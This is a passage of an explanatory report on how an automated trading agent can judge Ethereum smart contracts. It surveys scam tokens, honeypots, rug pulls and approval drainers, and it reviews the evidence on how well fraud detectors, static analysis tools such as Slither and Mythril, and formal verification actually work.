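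Next, the agent checks who controls the contract. Control by a single key is the weakest arrangement, because its holder can act alone and a thief needs to steal only that key. Some projects advertise that they have "renounced" ownership by assigning the owner role to an address nobody controls, but this disables only the functions that depend on that role. In a token contract named BitDao, Yin Wu and colleagues found that transfers depended on a stored value that a separate function could change. That function had the same name as a routine one that lowers a spending permission. An agent that searched for suspicious names, or read only the transfer function, would have missed this way to control transfers.

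### Honeypots

A honeypot is a contract that appears to offer money but keeps what the caller sends. It holds ether and seems to contain a programming mistake that would let anyone withdraw it, often after making a smaller payment. The caller sends the payment, the withdrawal does not work as expected, and the contract's author later collects both sums.

Research on detecting honeypots goes back to *The Art of the Scam* (2019), in which Torres, Steichen and State presented HoneyBadger. According to Yin Wu and colleagues, the tool explores a program's possible paths using symbols instead of particular inputs (symbolic execution) and compares those paths with handwritten rules for known honeypots.

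Honeypots can mislead an agent that relies on an ordinary vulnerability scanner. The scanner may report the honeypot's apparent mistake and label the contract vulnerable. That looks like a reason to call the contract if the agent has been told to find profitable opportunities. The agent needs to know who would lose money through the mistake, and a list of flaws does not include that information.

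### Tokens that harm their holders

The word "honeypot" now also covers tokens that people can buy but not sell, which target ordinary investors instead of would-be thieves. The purchase succeeds, the balance appears in the wallet, and the price rises, partly because buyers cannot sell. The holder sees nothing wrong until an attempt to sell fails. Yin Wu and colleagues report that the Squid Game token worked this way and cost its buyers more than $3.3 million. Its contract followed the standard token interface but blocked sales from all addresses except those the developer had exempted.

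The code sometimes contains an explicit warning. One confirmed scam contract in the same study has a function whose name suggests that it calculates fees, but it also cancels transfers to any address the owner has marked. Tokens being sold go to the exchange's pool, so the owner can block sales by marking the pool's address. The resulting error message includes the words "Can not sell this token". A trial sale on a copy of the chain might not have found this, because the owner could switch the restriction on after people had bought.

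Yin Wu and colleagues classified the traps in 269 malicious token contracts into six types. A contract can contain several types, and they counted 501 instances in all.

| Type of trap | What happens to the holder | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer restriction | The holder cannot sell or move the tokens | 224 |
| Unlimited minting | New tokens dilute the holder's share | 111 |
| Fee manipulation | The fee rises and consumes the proceeds of a sale | 71 |
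| Balance tampering | The recorded balance falls without the holder's permission | 59 |
| Unauthorised burning | Someone else destroys the holder's tokens | 20 |
| False logs | The contract reports a transfer that differs from the real one | 16 |

False logs are a particular problem for software. A contract can emit an event, a short record of what it has done, and many wallets and monitoring tools read these events instead of checking balances. An agent that confirms a purchase by reading the event relies solely on a record the contract produced. The agent should compare its balances before and after the trade, though a dishonest token also controls the function that reports how much of the token the agent holds. The safest evidence is how much of an established currency the agent can get back for the token.

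### Rug pulls

In a rug pull, a project's team takes the money that buyers have put into a token's trading pool. The ZHONGHUA token, an example from Hao Wu and colleagues, shows that some common signs of honesty are unreliable. The team locked its initial deposit in the pool, which buyers take as a promise that the money will stay there, and then pushed the price to 6.5 times its starting level. But the contract let one address send tokens it did not have, and the team used it to exchange 990 billion tokens for 5.884 ether from the pool. The price fell by a factor of about 4,000. The lock worked, but it covered only the team's deposit and could not prevent this sale.

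Hao Wu and colleagues collected 645 rug pulls with source code and trading history, and three specialists examined them by hand. They found sale restrictions in 203 contracts, balance tampering (including hidden minting) in 189, and changeable fees or external code in 144. These counts add up to 536, so at least 109 of the tokens had none of these features. A team that has left its deposit in the trading pool unlocked can withdraw the money through the pool's ordinary functions, without any malicious code. An agent that reads only the token contract will miss this, so it also has to check who can withdraw the pool's deposits, and when.

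Song and colleagues describe a kind of rug pull called a "soft pull", in which the team stops maintaining the project and gradually moves the money out. They also warn that teams forge audit reports, so an agent has to look for an audit on the auditor's own site.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. Hao Wu and colleagues cite about $85.4 million for 2024, while *How To Cook The Fragmented Rug Pull?* (Tran, Sohrabi and colleagues, 2025) cites more than $2 billion a year. Timing alone can't explain a gap this large, which probably reflects different definitions and ways of counting.

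### Drainers and the baited trading bots

A drainer steals tokens through an approval. The caller grants what looks like a routine request for permission, perhaps as one step in a trade. The thief takes the tokens later, so comparing balances before and after the call won't detect the drainer. An agent can limit the danger by approving only the amount needed for the current trade, revoking any remaining approval afterwards, and refusing any spender it has not identified.

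Automated traders encountered adversarial tokens years before language-model agents had wallets. Some bots make "sandwich" trades. When they see a large purchase waiting in the public transaction pool, they buy the same token first, let the purchase raise the price, and sell immediately afterwards. In March 2021 Nathan Worsley, who traded with bots himself, published two tokens named Salmonella and Listeria to catch these bots. CoinDesk (2021) reports that he gained 130 ether, then worth about $250,000, after a few hours' work. Most of the attention went to one victim, Ethermine, a large mining pool that had announced its trading strategy days before.

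Salmonella behaved like an ordinary token when its owner transferred it. When anyone else did, the contract delivered a tenth of the amount but emitted an event for the full amount. Worsley baited the bots with a purchase that looked profitable to front-run, and they bought the token ahead of it. The bots had a rule for recognising an opportunity but no adequate check that the token would behave as its interface specified.

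Worsley later found that he had also emptied about 17 other bots of smaller sums, according to Cryptonewz's *DeFi Sandwich Traders Get ‘Salmonella’*. The article puts his takings at more than 68 ether and then another 35, somewhat less than CoinDesk's figure. Within a few days the other traders had adjusted their bots to detect such tokens.

The adjustment did not protect bots against a different kind of trap. In June 2026, Jaredfromsubway.eth, one of the best-known sandwich bots, lost more than $7.5 million, according to Cointelegraph's *Notorious ‘sandwich attack’ bot Jaredfromsubway.eth exploited for $7.5M* (2026). Contracts controlled by the attacker induced the bot to grant approvals, which the attacker then used to take its tokens. In *The Predator Becomes the Prey*, the security company Blockaid attributes the loss to automated execution that gave standing approvals to unvetted contracts,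 and sees the same risk for trading firms and other institutions with automated strategies. *MEV Is a Trap and the Smartest Bots Are the Prey*, a post on a forum for this type of trading, collects more cases of bots caught in traps.

Speed is part of the problem. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, and a sandwich opportunity normally lasts no longer than that. A bot that stopped to investigate an unfamiliar token would lose the trade. Most tasks people give agents are less urgent, and an agent can also check tokens in advance and trade only those on its list.

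### How well the detectors work

RPHunter, the tool that Hao Wu and colleagues built from their 645 cases, searches a token's bytecode for the owner powers described above and builds a graph of how they connect. A second graph shows how tokens move between wallets and includes signs of market manipulation. A neural network trained on both graphs learns how much weight to give each. On the researchers' own dataset, 95.3% of the tool's flags were correct and it found 93.8% of the rug pulls. Because it needs trading data, it is less useful to an agent that wants to be among a token's first buyers.

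Hao Wu and colleagues then ran the tool on 9,528 newly created Ethereum tokens, and it flagged 4,801. A manual check of a random sample of the flagged tokens found that 90.7% were rug pulls, which implies about 4,350 real rug pulls and 450 false alarms among all those flagged. This check doesn't show how many rug pulls the tool missed. Even if it missed none, only about 5,170 of the tokens were honest, so the false positive rate was at least 8.6%.

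Precision was high partly because fraud was common among these tokens. Suppose an agent deals mostly in established tokens, and 100 out of 10,000 are frauds. With a recall of 94% and a false positive rate of 9%, the tool would flag 94 of the frauds and 891 honest tokens, so fewer than one in ten flags would be correct.

Researchers disagree about how common fraud is. Song and colleagues report that rug pulls often make up less than 5% of real data, far below the share that Hao Wu and colleagues found among new tokens. The detector built by Song's team, a small neural network that uses code features, trading data and social-media activity, reached 92.7% accuracy but an F1 score of only 0.787. The F1 score combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, and is low if either of them is low. Reputation labels on explorers do not help much. Yin Wu and colleagues report that in July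 2025 only 2,147 of the 1,646,089 token contracts listed on Etherscan had an "OK" or "Neutral" reputation. They take this as a sign that suspicious or unverified tokens dominate, but most tokens may simply be unrated.

TrapHunter, by Yin Wu and colleagues, looks for abnormal behavior by comparing each function in the token's source code with the same function in OpenZeppelin's widely used reference version. Where they differ, the tool works out which stored values the function reads and which other functions can change them. This is how it found the switch in BitDao. A language model then judges, by majority vote over three runs, whether the difference amounts to one of the six types of trap. Finally, TrapHunter replays the suspicious sequence of calls on a copy of the chain to see whether the harm occurs.

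The tool averaged 81.8% precision and 85.4% recall with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model. It found 92% of transfer restrictions, and 90% of its transfer-restriction flags were right. Only 28% of its balance-tampering flags were right, because some legitimate tokens also adjust balances outside ordinary transfers.

The language model mainly helps the tool find more traps. When Yin Wu and colleagues replaced it with automated testing that ran more than five million trial transactions per contract, precision rose to 99% but recall fell to 50%. The model is also slow. An average check took about two and a half minutes with DeepSeek and around 15 minutes with the other two models.

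TrapHunter's reported recall of 87% with GPT-5 is probably too high. That figure counts 436 of the 501 trap instances as found, but the replay confirmed only 373 of them. Yin Wu and colleagues describe the other 63 as false positives by the model, so they should not count towards recall. Without them, recall is 74%.

SmartIntentV2, Huang and colleagues' detector, takes a third approach. It is a neural network trained on 16,000 contracts to assign ten labels, including "Fee", "Blacklist", "Mint" and "Honeypot". On a separate set of 10,000 contracts, its F1 score over all labels was 0.928. However, most of the labels describe a power or feature, so a correct "Fee" label shows that the contract has adjustable fees but not whether the owner means to abuse them.

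The score for honeypots alone was 0.63. The published rates imply that the test set had 112 honeypots, and that the network found 77 of them and raised 55 false alarms. Its accuracy on this label was 99.1%, but a program that never flagged a contract as a honeypot would have reached 98.9%, so accuracy is close to meaningless for a rare type of fraud.

Huang and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 the task with definitions of the labels but no worked examples, and it scored 0.56. GPT-4o-mini found 92% of the labels, but only 37% of its flags were correct. Both models are now old, and Huang and colleagues regard the scores without examples as a lower bound.

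### Do the results carry over to new traps?

Yin Wu and colleagues ran their main test of TrapHunter on the same 269 contracts from which they had derived its six trap types, so the test gives little evidence of how well the tool detects unfamiliar traps. Because all 269 contracts were malicious, the test also could not measure how often the tool flags legitimate tokens.

A smaller test addressed both points. Yin Wu and colleagues collected 48 fresh token contracts with published source code from Ethereum, inspected them by hand, and judged that 25 contained traps. TrapHunter, using GPT-5, flagged all 25, but also 6 of the other 23, a false positive rate of 26%. Its true recall may be below 100%, since a tool that found only 89% of such contracts would still catch all 25 about one time in twenty. TrapHunter also missed two of the six cases of unlimited minting and flagged those contracts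 only because they contained other traps, so a contract with a single, unusual trap would be harder to catch.

Detectors that learn from labelled examples depend even more on past cases. Huang and colleagues expect new kinds of malicious intent to appear and plan to retrain part of their network on new samples when that happens. They also removed ambiguous and highly disputed contracts from their data, which makes the test easier than an agent's real work. Rules about trading behavior also go out of date. Tran and colleagues classify 105,434 of 303,614 short-lived trading pools as a rug-pull variant that earlier rules miss, though they identified these pools using their own rule.

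Comparing code with a trusted reference version should catch new tricks better than checking it against a list of known traps, because any unexplained difference stands out. TrapHunter loses some of this advantage by asking the model to fit each difference into one of six types. The approach also needs a reference version, which tokens have because they share a standard interface and most developers start from the same library. A new lending market, game or investment fund may not have one, and then the agent has to analyse what the code does.

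## What static analysis catches and misses

Static analysis tools check a program for faults without running it. They don't need a reference version to compare it with, many are free, and the fastest finish in about a second, so an agent could run one before every call. Developers and auditors can judge each warning themselves, but an agent acting alone has to know in advance how much to trust a warning or the absence of one.

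### How the tools work

Slither, from Trail of Bits, searches source code for patterns and traces how data moves through it. According to *Slither* (Feist, Grieco and Groce, 2019), the tool rewrites each function in a simpler language of fewer than 40 instructions and maps the order in which those instructions can run. It then works out which functions read or write each stored value, and which values a caller can influence. A detector is a rule about these facts. For example, Slither treats a function as unprotected if it never directly compares the caller's address with anything. Feist and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut sometimes labels protected functions as unprotected, and vice versa. Slither had more than twenty detectors in 2019 and 93 by late 2024, according to *Leveraging Slither and Interval Analysis to build a Static Analysis Tool* (2024).

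Oyente, one of the first analysis tools for Ethereum, and Mythril, from Consensys, use symbolic execution. They represent an input to a function, such as an amount, as a symbol x instead of a specific number. They then follow each branch of the code, collect the conditions x must meet to reach it, and pass those conditions to a solver, which looks for values that satisfy them all. Both tools work on bytecode, so an agent can use them on a contract without published source.

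Suppose an old contract stores numbers in 8 bits and allows a withdrawal of x if the balance minus x is at least zero. The tool uses the solver to check whether someone with a balance of 5 can withdraw more than 5. The solver finds that x = 6 works, because 5 − 6 wraps round to 255. The developer's check can never fail, and the tool now has an input that exposes the flaw.

The number of paths limits this method. A function with 20 independent branches has about a million paths, and calling it twice in a row produces about a trillion. A tool that reaches its time limit leaves the remaining paths unexamined, and any of them may contain a flaw.

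Fuzzing complements both methods by running the contract. Echidna, also from Trail of Bits, tries many generated inputs and checks whether a property written by the user still holds, such as "the contract holds at least as much ether as it owes its depositors". Echidna can show the calls that broke the property, but if it finds none, an input it did not try may still break it. An agent examining a stranger's contract would also have to write its own property to test. *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali, 2026) left Echidna out of its comparison because Echidna's results depend heavily on what the user supplies.

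### A withdrawal function in three versions

This function lets depositors withdraw their whole balance. `msg.sender` is the caller's address. The code is adapted to current Solidity from a textbook example in Feist and colleagues' paper.

```solidity
function withdraw() public {
    uint256 amount = balances[msg.sender];
    (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
    require(ok);
    balances[msg.sender] = 0;
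}
```

The `require` line undoes the function's changes if the payment fails. The function pays before it sets the balance to zero, which is the reentrancy mistake that an attacker used to steal from The DAO.

A detector for this mistake tracks which stored values the function reads, where it hands control to outside code, and which stored values it writes afterwards. Here the function reads `balances`, calls an address that the caller controls, and then writes to `balances`, so the detector raises an alarm. The corrected version contains the same instructions in a different order:

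```solidity
function withdraw() public {
    uint256 amount = balances[msg.sender];
    balances[msg.sender] = 0;
    (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
    require(ok);
}
```

The function now writes nothing after the payment, so the detector passes it.

Now suppose the developer adds the line `withdrawals += 1;` at the end of the corrected version, to count withdrawals for a statistics page. The function again writes to storage after calling outside code. But a caller who re-enters gets no extra ether, and the counter rises by two, as it would after two separate withdrawals. Feist and colleagues call such reentrancy benign and count a warning about it as a false positive. A detector that checks only the order of the call and the write will flag both this function and the dangerous one.

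Tools differ in which code they flag as reentrancy. Ressi, Spanò and colleagues compared the rules of a dozen tools in *Reentrancy Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2026), sometimes by reading the tools' source code because the documentation was incomplete. Solhint, a simple style checker, warns about any write after an outside call. Slither has five variants of the rule, some of which cover benign effects. Mythril warns only if the call passes on more than 2,300 units of gas, since the recipient needs more than that to call back. Oyente tests whether the conditions for reaching the payment would still hold in a nested call.

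Static analysis can give nearly identical warnings for dangerous and harmless versions of a real contract. Feist and colleagues counted The DAO as a success for Slither because the tool reported the flaw the attacker had used. But Koutavas, Lin and Tzevelekos (2025), in *Open-World Assertion Checking for Smart Contracts via Game Semantics*, ran Slither on the original contract and a corrected one and got effectively the same warnings. An agent could not have told from either list which version it had.

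### Comparisons up to 2024

*Empirical Review of Automated Analysis Tools on 47,587 Ethereum Smart Contracts* (Durieux and Abreu, 2019) tested nine tools on 69 contracts with 115 known flaws. Together the tools found 48 flaws, or 42%. Mythril found the most, 31, and Mythril and Slither together found 42. The tools found 19 of 22 arithmetic errors and 7 of 8 reentrancy flaws, but only 5 of 19 access-control flaws and none of the 31 flaws involving predictable random numbers.

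The same tools then examined 47,518 contracts from the Ethereum blockchain, and at least one tool flagged 44,589 of them, or 94%. Durieux and Abreu did not know which of these contracts had real flaws, but they took the figure as a sign of many false alarms. The tools seldom agreed. At least one tool reported reentrancy in 14,747 contracts, but four or more reported it in only 133.

Agreement between tools can mislead an agent. In 15 of the contracts that HoneyBadger, the honeypot detector among the nine tools, identified as reentrancy honeypots, three other tools reported a reentrancy flaw. If HoneyBadger was right, the flaw those three tools agreed on was bait for would-be attackers.

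Researchers also began planting flaws in contracts so that they knew what a tool should find. Ghaleb (2020), in *How Effective are Smart Contract Analysis Tools?*, planted 9,369 flaws in 50 contracts. The six tools he tested missed some flaws of types they were supposed to detect, and all raised many false alarms.

*Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Smart Contracts* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2024) tested eight tools on 788 files with 10,394 flaws. Of these, 9,606 came from an earlier collection of planted flaws, so the results mostly reflect how well the tools find standard mistakes. An unnamed commercial tool found 72% of the flaws and Slither found 36%, but only 3.4% and 1.2% of their reports, respectively, were correct. Together, the commercial tool and Securify2 found 91.5% of the flaws, but still only about 3% of their reports were correct. Counting only flaws that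 a majority of tools reported raised the share of correct reports to 36% but cut the share of flaws found to 7%.

One of Slither's rules produces false alarms and still misses the real flaw. Some games and lotteries derive "random" numbers from the time of a block, which an attacker may be able to predict. Slither looks for this flaw by finding code that divides a value based on the block's time and keeps the remainder. Li and colleagues report that in a token called PESA, it flagged seven lines that calculate leap years, hours, minutes and weekdays. *A Risk-Stratified Benchmark Dataset for Bad Randomness (SWC-120) Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested a newer version of Slither on 1,752 contracts with predictable random numbers, and Slither detected none of them. Mythril also missed all 56 vulnerable contracts in a smaller sample. Both tools' rules for this flaw covered only narrow forms of it.

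In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2023) ran five tools on the contracts behind 127 real attacks to see whether the tools would have given warning. The attacks had cost $2.3 billion in total. For 95 of them, none of the tools had a rule covering the type of flaw. The tools detected the flaw in 11 of the other 32. All 11 were reentrancy flaws, and they accounted for about $150 million of the losses. Slither found all of them, Mythril found one, and the other three tools found none.

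This test favours the tools in one respect, because a correct warning counts as a prevented attack even if it appears in a long list. Slither's reentrancy rules produced 69 other findings, which were false alarms, harmless, or at least not what the attackers used. Chaliasos and colleagues cite a survey by Perez and Livshits of about 23,000 contracts that six research projects had reported as vulnerable. Attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of them. Some of the others may have had real flaws but held too little money to attract a thief.

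### Newer results on reentrancy

Evaluations from 2026 confirm that some tools can detect reentrancy well, but performance varies greatly between tools. The table compares recall for Slither and Mythril across five studies.

| Study | Reentrancy test set | Slither | Mythril |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durieux and Abreu | 8 flaws in a curated collection | 88% | 63% |
| Li and colleagues | 1,434 flaws, many of them planted | 86% | 7% |
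| Chaliasos and colleagues | 13 real attacks | 85% | 8% |
| Abdelaziz and colleagues | 95 vulnerable contracts | 99% | 20% |
| Ressi and colleagues | About 120 vulnerable contracts from older collections | 95% | 48% |
| Ressi and colleagues | Short test contracts with modern features | 82% | 66% |

Slither found at least 82% of the flaws in every set, while Mythril found between 7% and 66%. In the study by Abdelaziz and colleagues, Mythril wrongly flagged 6 of 90 safe contracts, compared with 16 for Slither. But Mythril took an average of 12 minutes per contract, which may be too long for an agent waiting to trade, while Slither took 1.3 seconds.

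A tool that scores well on one test set can do poorly on another. ConFuzzius, a fuzzer with built-in rules, missed only 2 of the 95 vulnerable contracts in the same study, but in the test by Chaliasos and colleagues it found none of the reentrancy flaws behind the 13 real attacks. Contracts that attract attackers tend to be larger and more complex than those in test collections, which probably explains part of the difference.

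Solidity also changes faster than many of the tools. Ressi and colleagues wrote 143 short contracts to test modern Solidity features one at a time, and four of the 12 tools they tested failed on every contract. Slither ran on all of them, but its precision was 71%, compared with 88% on the older contracts. Tools also fail on old code. In *Automated Vulnerability Injection in Smart Contracts Using Large Language Models* (2026), all three tools failed to analyse the same 13 of 32 contracts, partly because of outdated Solidity. On the other 19, a small sample, Slither raised no false alarms but found only 11 of the flaws.

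### Why flaws in business logic escape

Abdelaziz and colleagues tested only reentrancy, arithmetic errors and functions that let a stranger destroy the contract. They left out price manipulation and flash-loan attacks because most of the tools offer little or no support for detecting them, and the scores would have been close to zero.

The detectors described so far look for patterns that are suspicious in almost any contract. They miss errors in business logic, the rules that follow from a particular contract's purpose, such as who may borrow and how much. The tools have no description of that purpose, so they can't detect code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing.

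*LogicScan* (Gao, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of Euler Finance, a lending project that lost about $197 million in March 2023. One of its functions let users donate part of their deposit to the project's reserves. The function checked that the user had enough tokens to donate, but not that the remaining deposit still covered the user's loans. An attacker could therefore push one of their own accounts into default and profit from the cheap sale of its collateral.

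The function was missing a check, though none of its lines was wrong. The same function would be complete in a contract that accepts donations and makes no loans. To notice the omission, a reviewer has to know that Euler was a lender and that a lender must keep its loans covered.

Gao and colleagues tested Slither on 70 such logic flaws from contracts that attackers had exploited. It found one and raised 285 false alarms. On 134 more from audit contests, it found none and raised 341 false alarms. These flaws are also common causes of loss. Chaliasos and colleagues found that missing logic or checks played a part in 42 of the 127 attacks and price manipulation in 29, and that none of the five tools had a rule for either.

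A person can supply the missing description by writing down properties the contract should always have. Chaliasos and colleagues estimate that tools which test or prove such properties could have prevented 47 of the attacks. This figure is optimistic because they did not run those tools and they assumed that somebody would have written the right property beforehand. Koutavas and colleagues' own tool, YulTracer, found the flaw in The DAO and raised no alarm on the corrected version, but it needed properties written by a person and limits on how many sequences of calls to explore.

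Static analysis can also miss malicious contracts. Slither takes an owner's special permissions into account to reduce false alarms, and Feist and colleagues consider reentrancy less severe if only the owner can exploit it. That makes sense for developers checking their own contracts, but an agent dealing with a stranger's contract may be robbed by its owner. Nine of the 127 attacks involved a contract disguised as a token, and none of the five tools had a rule for this category either.

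### What an agent can do with the report

An agent should first check that the tool completed its analysis, and should record a crash or timeout as "undetermined". On the benchmark of Li and colleagues, a symbolic execution tool called Manticore reported no flaws, mainly because it timed out on 626 of the 788 files. A script that only counted warnings would have recorded all of those files as clean.

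The value of a clean report depends on the tool and the type of flaw. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 contracts have a reentrancy flaw, and the error rates that Abdelaziz and colleagues measured apply. Slither would pass 741 contracts, about one of them flawed, so a clean report would reduce the chance of a reentrancy flaw from 10% to about 0.1%. Mythril would pass 920, including 80 flawed ones, so a clean report would reduce the chance only to 8.7%. The figure for Slither is probably too optimistic for complicated contracts, because its recall was lower on the harder tests.

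A clean report from Slither leaves the chance of a business logic flaw almost unchanged, since the tool found only one of the 204 that Gao and colleagues tested. The report also doesn't show that the owner is honest. An agent can therefore use it to rule out some familiar mistakes, but not as sufficient reason to send money.

A long list of warnings is also weak evidence that a contract is unsafe. An agent that refused every contract flagged by any of the nine tools Durieux and Abreu tested would have refused 94% of the contracts they collected from Ethereum. It would do better to consider the type of each warning than the number of warnings. In the example of 1,000 contracts, Slither would raise reentrancy alarms on 259, and 99 of these (38%) would be correct. That rate justifies holding back a large deposit until the agent has examined the function. The same warning matters less for a single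 purchase that leaves nothing in the contract.

Human auditors do this sorting by hand. Chaliasos and colleagues surveyed auditors and found that 76% spent at most a fifth of their audit time on security tools. An agent could pass the warnings to a language model, but *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu, 2026) found that models do not check such outside information rigorously.

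Slither can also list facts about a contract, which an agent may find more useful than its warnings. These include the functions that require special permission, the stored values that the owner can change, and any limit on creating new tokens. The agent can then see within seconds which powers to investigate, even if no detector has a rule for how the owner might abuse them. The list alone does not establish whether the contract is safe.

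## What a formal proof establishes about a contract

Static analysis tools miss contract mistakes that fit none of their rules. In formal verification, a person or a model first writes down a property that the contract should have. A successful proof shows that the contract has this property even for inputs that nobody thought to test, but it doesn't establish any other property.

### From a property to a proof

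A token contract records each holder's balance and the total supply. The balances should always add up to the recorded supply. A property that holds in every state the contract can reach is called an invariant.

The function below moves tokens from the caller to another account, but it contains a mistake. It is based on an example in a white paper by Certora (2022), whose verification tool has found the same kind of mistake in real contracts.

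```solidity
function transfer(address recipient, uint256 amount) public {
    uint256 senderBefore = balances[msg.sender];
    uint256 recipientBefore = balances[recipient];
    balances[msg.sender] = senderBefore - amount;
    balances[recipient] = recipientBefore + amount;
}
```

The tool translates the function and the property into logical formulas, with symbols for the accounts and amounts. Suppose the sum of all balances, S, equals the recorded supply, T, before the call. If the sender and the recipient are different accounts, the sum afterwards is S − amount + amount, which is still S. If they are the same account, the last line overwrites the result of the line before it, and the sum becomes S + amount.

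A solver then searches for values that make S = T before the call and S ≠ T after it. Here it finds a counterexample in which a holder with 10 tokens sends 4 to their own account. The function reads the balance of 10 twice, writes 6, and then writes 14, leaving the holder with four extra tokens. From this, the developer can see that the function reads the recipient's balance too early. If it reads that balance after reducing the sender's, it writes 6 and then 10.

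For the corrected function, the solver can show that no such values exist. The tool does the same for every other function and checks that the property holds when the contract is created. These steps prove that the property holds after any number of calls in any order, because it is true at the start and no call can make it false.

A counterexample may start from a state that the real contract can't reach, as with the auction contract that Wesley and colleagues analysed. Certora's *Tracking Sums*, a page of sample specifications, includes the property that no two holders together own more than the total supply. If three holders had 5 tokens each and the recorded supply were 10, every pair would satisfy this property, but a transfer of 5 tokens from one holder to another would break it. A correct token never has such balances, because they add up to 15. The developer can rule them out by first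 proving the stronger property that all balances add up to the supply.

### Harm that the invariant allows

Suppose the token's owner can call a function that moves any holder's tokens to the owner's account. If an agent holds 40 of the 100 tokens and the owner holds 60, the call leaves the agent with none and the owner with 100. The balances still add up to the supply, so a tool would correctly prove the invariant for this contract. A ban on selling, the most common trap among the malicious tokens that Yin Wu and colleagues classified, changes no balances and would also pass. Unlimited minting would pass too, as long as the contract adds the new tokens to the recorded supply.

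An agent needs properties about its own account. For example, only the agent, or a spender within the limit the agent approved, should be able to lower the agent's balance. A tool can check this by recording the balance, letting someone else call any function with any arguments, and comparing the balance afterwards. The owner's function would fail this test.

The ban on selling would pass again, because it doesn't change the balance. To catch it, the agent has to check another property, for example that a holder can always transfer tokens to the trading pool. An honest stablecoin whose issuer can freeze accounts also fails that check. The agent then knows for certain that the issuer has this power, but still has to decide whether to trust the issuer with it.

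### What each tool assumes

The Certora Prover analyses bytecode, so its proofs don't depend on the Solidity compiler. To finish in a reasonable time, it simplifies the contract. It may follow a loop only a fixed number of times, or replace a complicated function with a summary such as "returns some number". Certora's *Prover Approximations* warns that these simplifications can hide real bugs. By default, the Prover checks for any behavior left out when it simplifies loops and similar constructs. Users can switch to an "optimistic" mode that ignores such behavior, and can also skip comparing a summary with the function it replaces. An agent that relies on a Certora proof therefore needs to know which settings the user chose.

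The SMTChecker, part of the Solidity compiler, tries to prove assertions that developers write into the source code. An assertion is a condition that should always be true. Solidity's *SMTChecker and Formal Verification* demonstrates the tool on a contract that moves a robot diagonally across a grid, starting from (0, 0). The tool proves that x + y stays even however many moves the robot makes, since each move changes the sum by −2, 0 or 2. Given the false assertion that the robot never reaches (2, 4), the tool returns four calls that take the robot there.

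By default, the SMTChecker assumes that any other contract the code calls might do anything, including call back. This is a sensible precaution for an agent too, because the deployed contract may differ from the source code given to the compiler. The Ethereum Foundation's *smtchecker and synthesis of external functions* (2021) introduces a feature that, when a property fails, can work out what the unknown contract would have to do to break it. If the solver runs out of time, the tool warns that a violation "might happen", and an agent should record that result as undetermined.

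*KEVM* starts instead from a formal definition of Ethereum's bytecode language. The definition is executable, so its developers could check that it matches the real system by running it on Ethereum's official test suite. They then used it to verify two ERC-20 tokens written in different languages. In *Semantic Verification of Ethereum Smart Contracts*, Plessberger (2026) studies KEVM and two higher-level tools built on it, ACT and Kontrol.

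*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) cites Securify and VerX as tools that prove properties of a contract for all executions. Securify has built-in patterns, so an agent could run it without writing a property. VerX handles properties that span several transactions, such as a rule that a crowdfunding contract never both pays the organiser and refunds the backers.

| Tool | Who supplies the property | What a proof takes for granted |
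|---|---|---|
| Certora Prover | The user | The simplified contract includes all relevant behavior |
| SMTChecker | The developer, through assertions; some checks are built in | The compiler translates the source correctly |
| KEVM | The user | The formal definition matches what Ethereum nodes do |
| Securify | The tool's developers, as fixed patterns | Matching a pattern really implies the property |
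| VerX | The user | Callbacks from other contracts add no new behavior |

Every proof also depends on the verification software itself being free of relevant bugs.

### What the proof about Balancer covered

Certora's formal verification of Balancer, whose pools attackers robbed in 2025, had a narrow scope. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) lists three source files from one exact version of the code, including the file for the pool type that the attackers robbed. It states that the contracts are correct "with respect to the formal rules" that the Balancer and Certora teams wrote. The two rules described earlier required only that the number of shares never exceed the recorded total and never grow unless the pool's assets grew.

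Both rules can hold while a pool loses tokens. Suppose a pool holds 100 tokens and has issued 100 shares, so each share is worth one token. A trader swaps back and forth and, through rounding errors, takes out one token more than they put in. The shares still add up to the total, and the pool has issued no new ones, so both rules hold. But the pool now has 99 tokens, and each share is worth 0.99. Certora has since identified a rule that would have caught this, namely that no operation may reduce the value of a share.

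Specialists still disagree about how to specify correct rounding. The usual rule of thumb, which Certora cites, is that rounding should always favor the pool over the trader. Trail of Bits considers this rule insufficient because it can miss errors that arise over several operations in a row. For the next version of Balancer, Certora proved that a trader can't gain by swapping one token for another and back. It used a simplified pool because the full contract was too complex for the tool, and it acknowledges that this property does not exclude every exploit.

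### Assumptions and versions

According to Ghosh, the value of a proof depends on which property it covers, what it assumes and which version of the code it concerns. The property proved for Balancer was too weak. At KelpDAO, an assumption would have failed. The bridge contract worked as designed, according to Runtime Verification. Someone could have proved beforehand that the contract releases tokens only when its verifier approves, and that proof would have remained correct throughout the theft, but it would not have shown whether attackers could take over the verifier.

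A proof can also be about a description of the software instead of the software itself. Category Labs, which verified parts of the software for the Monad blockchain, began with a proof about a model of its balance checks. Its engineers later proved that the actual function was equivalent to the model, as Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* explains. Starting with the model let them look for design mistakes before anyone had written the code.

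Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, describes several failures of verified software in *A shallow dive into formal verification* (2026). In one case, a researcher found in November 2025 that a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen produced different keys and signatures from the same input on different computers. The mistake was in code for particular processors, which the company had not fully verified. In Buterin's examples, the developers had either verified only part of the code or forgotten to specify an important property.

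Bhargavan (2026) writes in Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that a supplier should state what it has verified, against which specification and under which assumptions. Cryspen has begun to revise its documentation accordingly. An agent needs the same details from a contract's developers, in a form it can compare with the code.

The comparison includes the contract's version, as it does for an audit, and an upgrade makes the old proof obsolete. Developers can run the tool again with the same properties after an upgrade, which Certora presents as an advantage over hiring auditors for each change. But the properties may also need to change. Trail of Bits gives the example of a function that correctly rounds up until an update requires it to round down.

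### Asking the supplier for a proof

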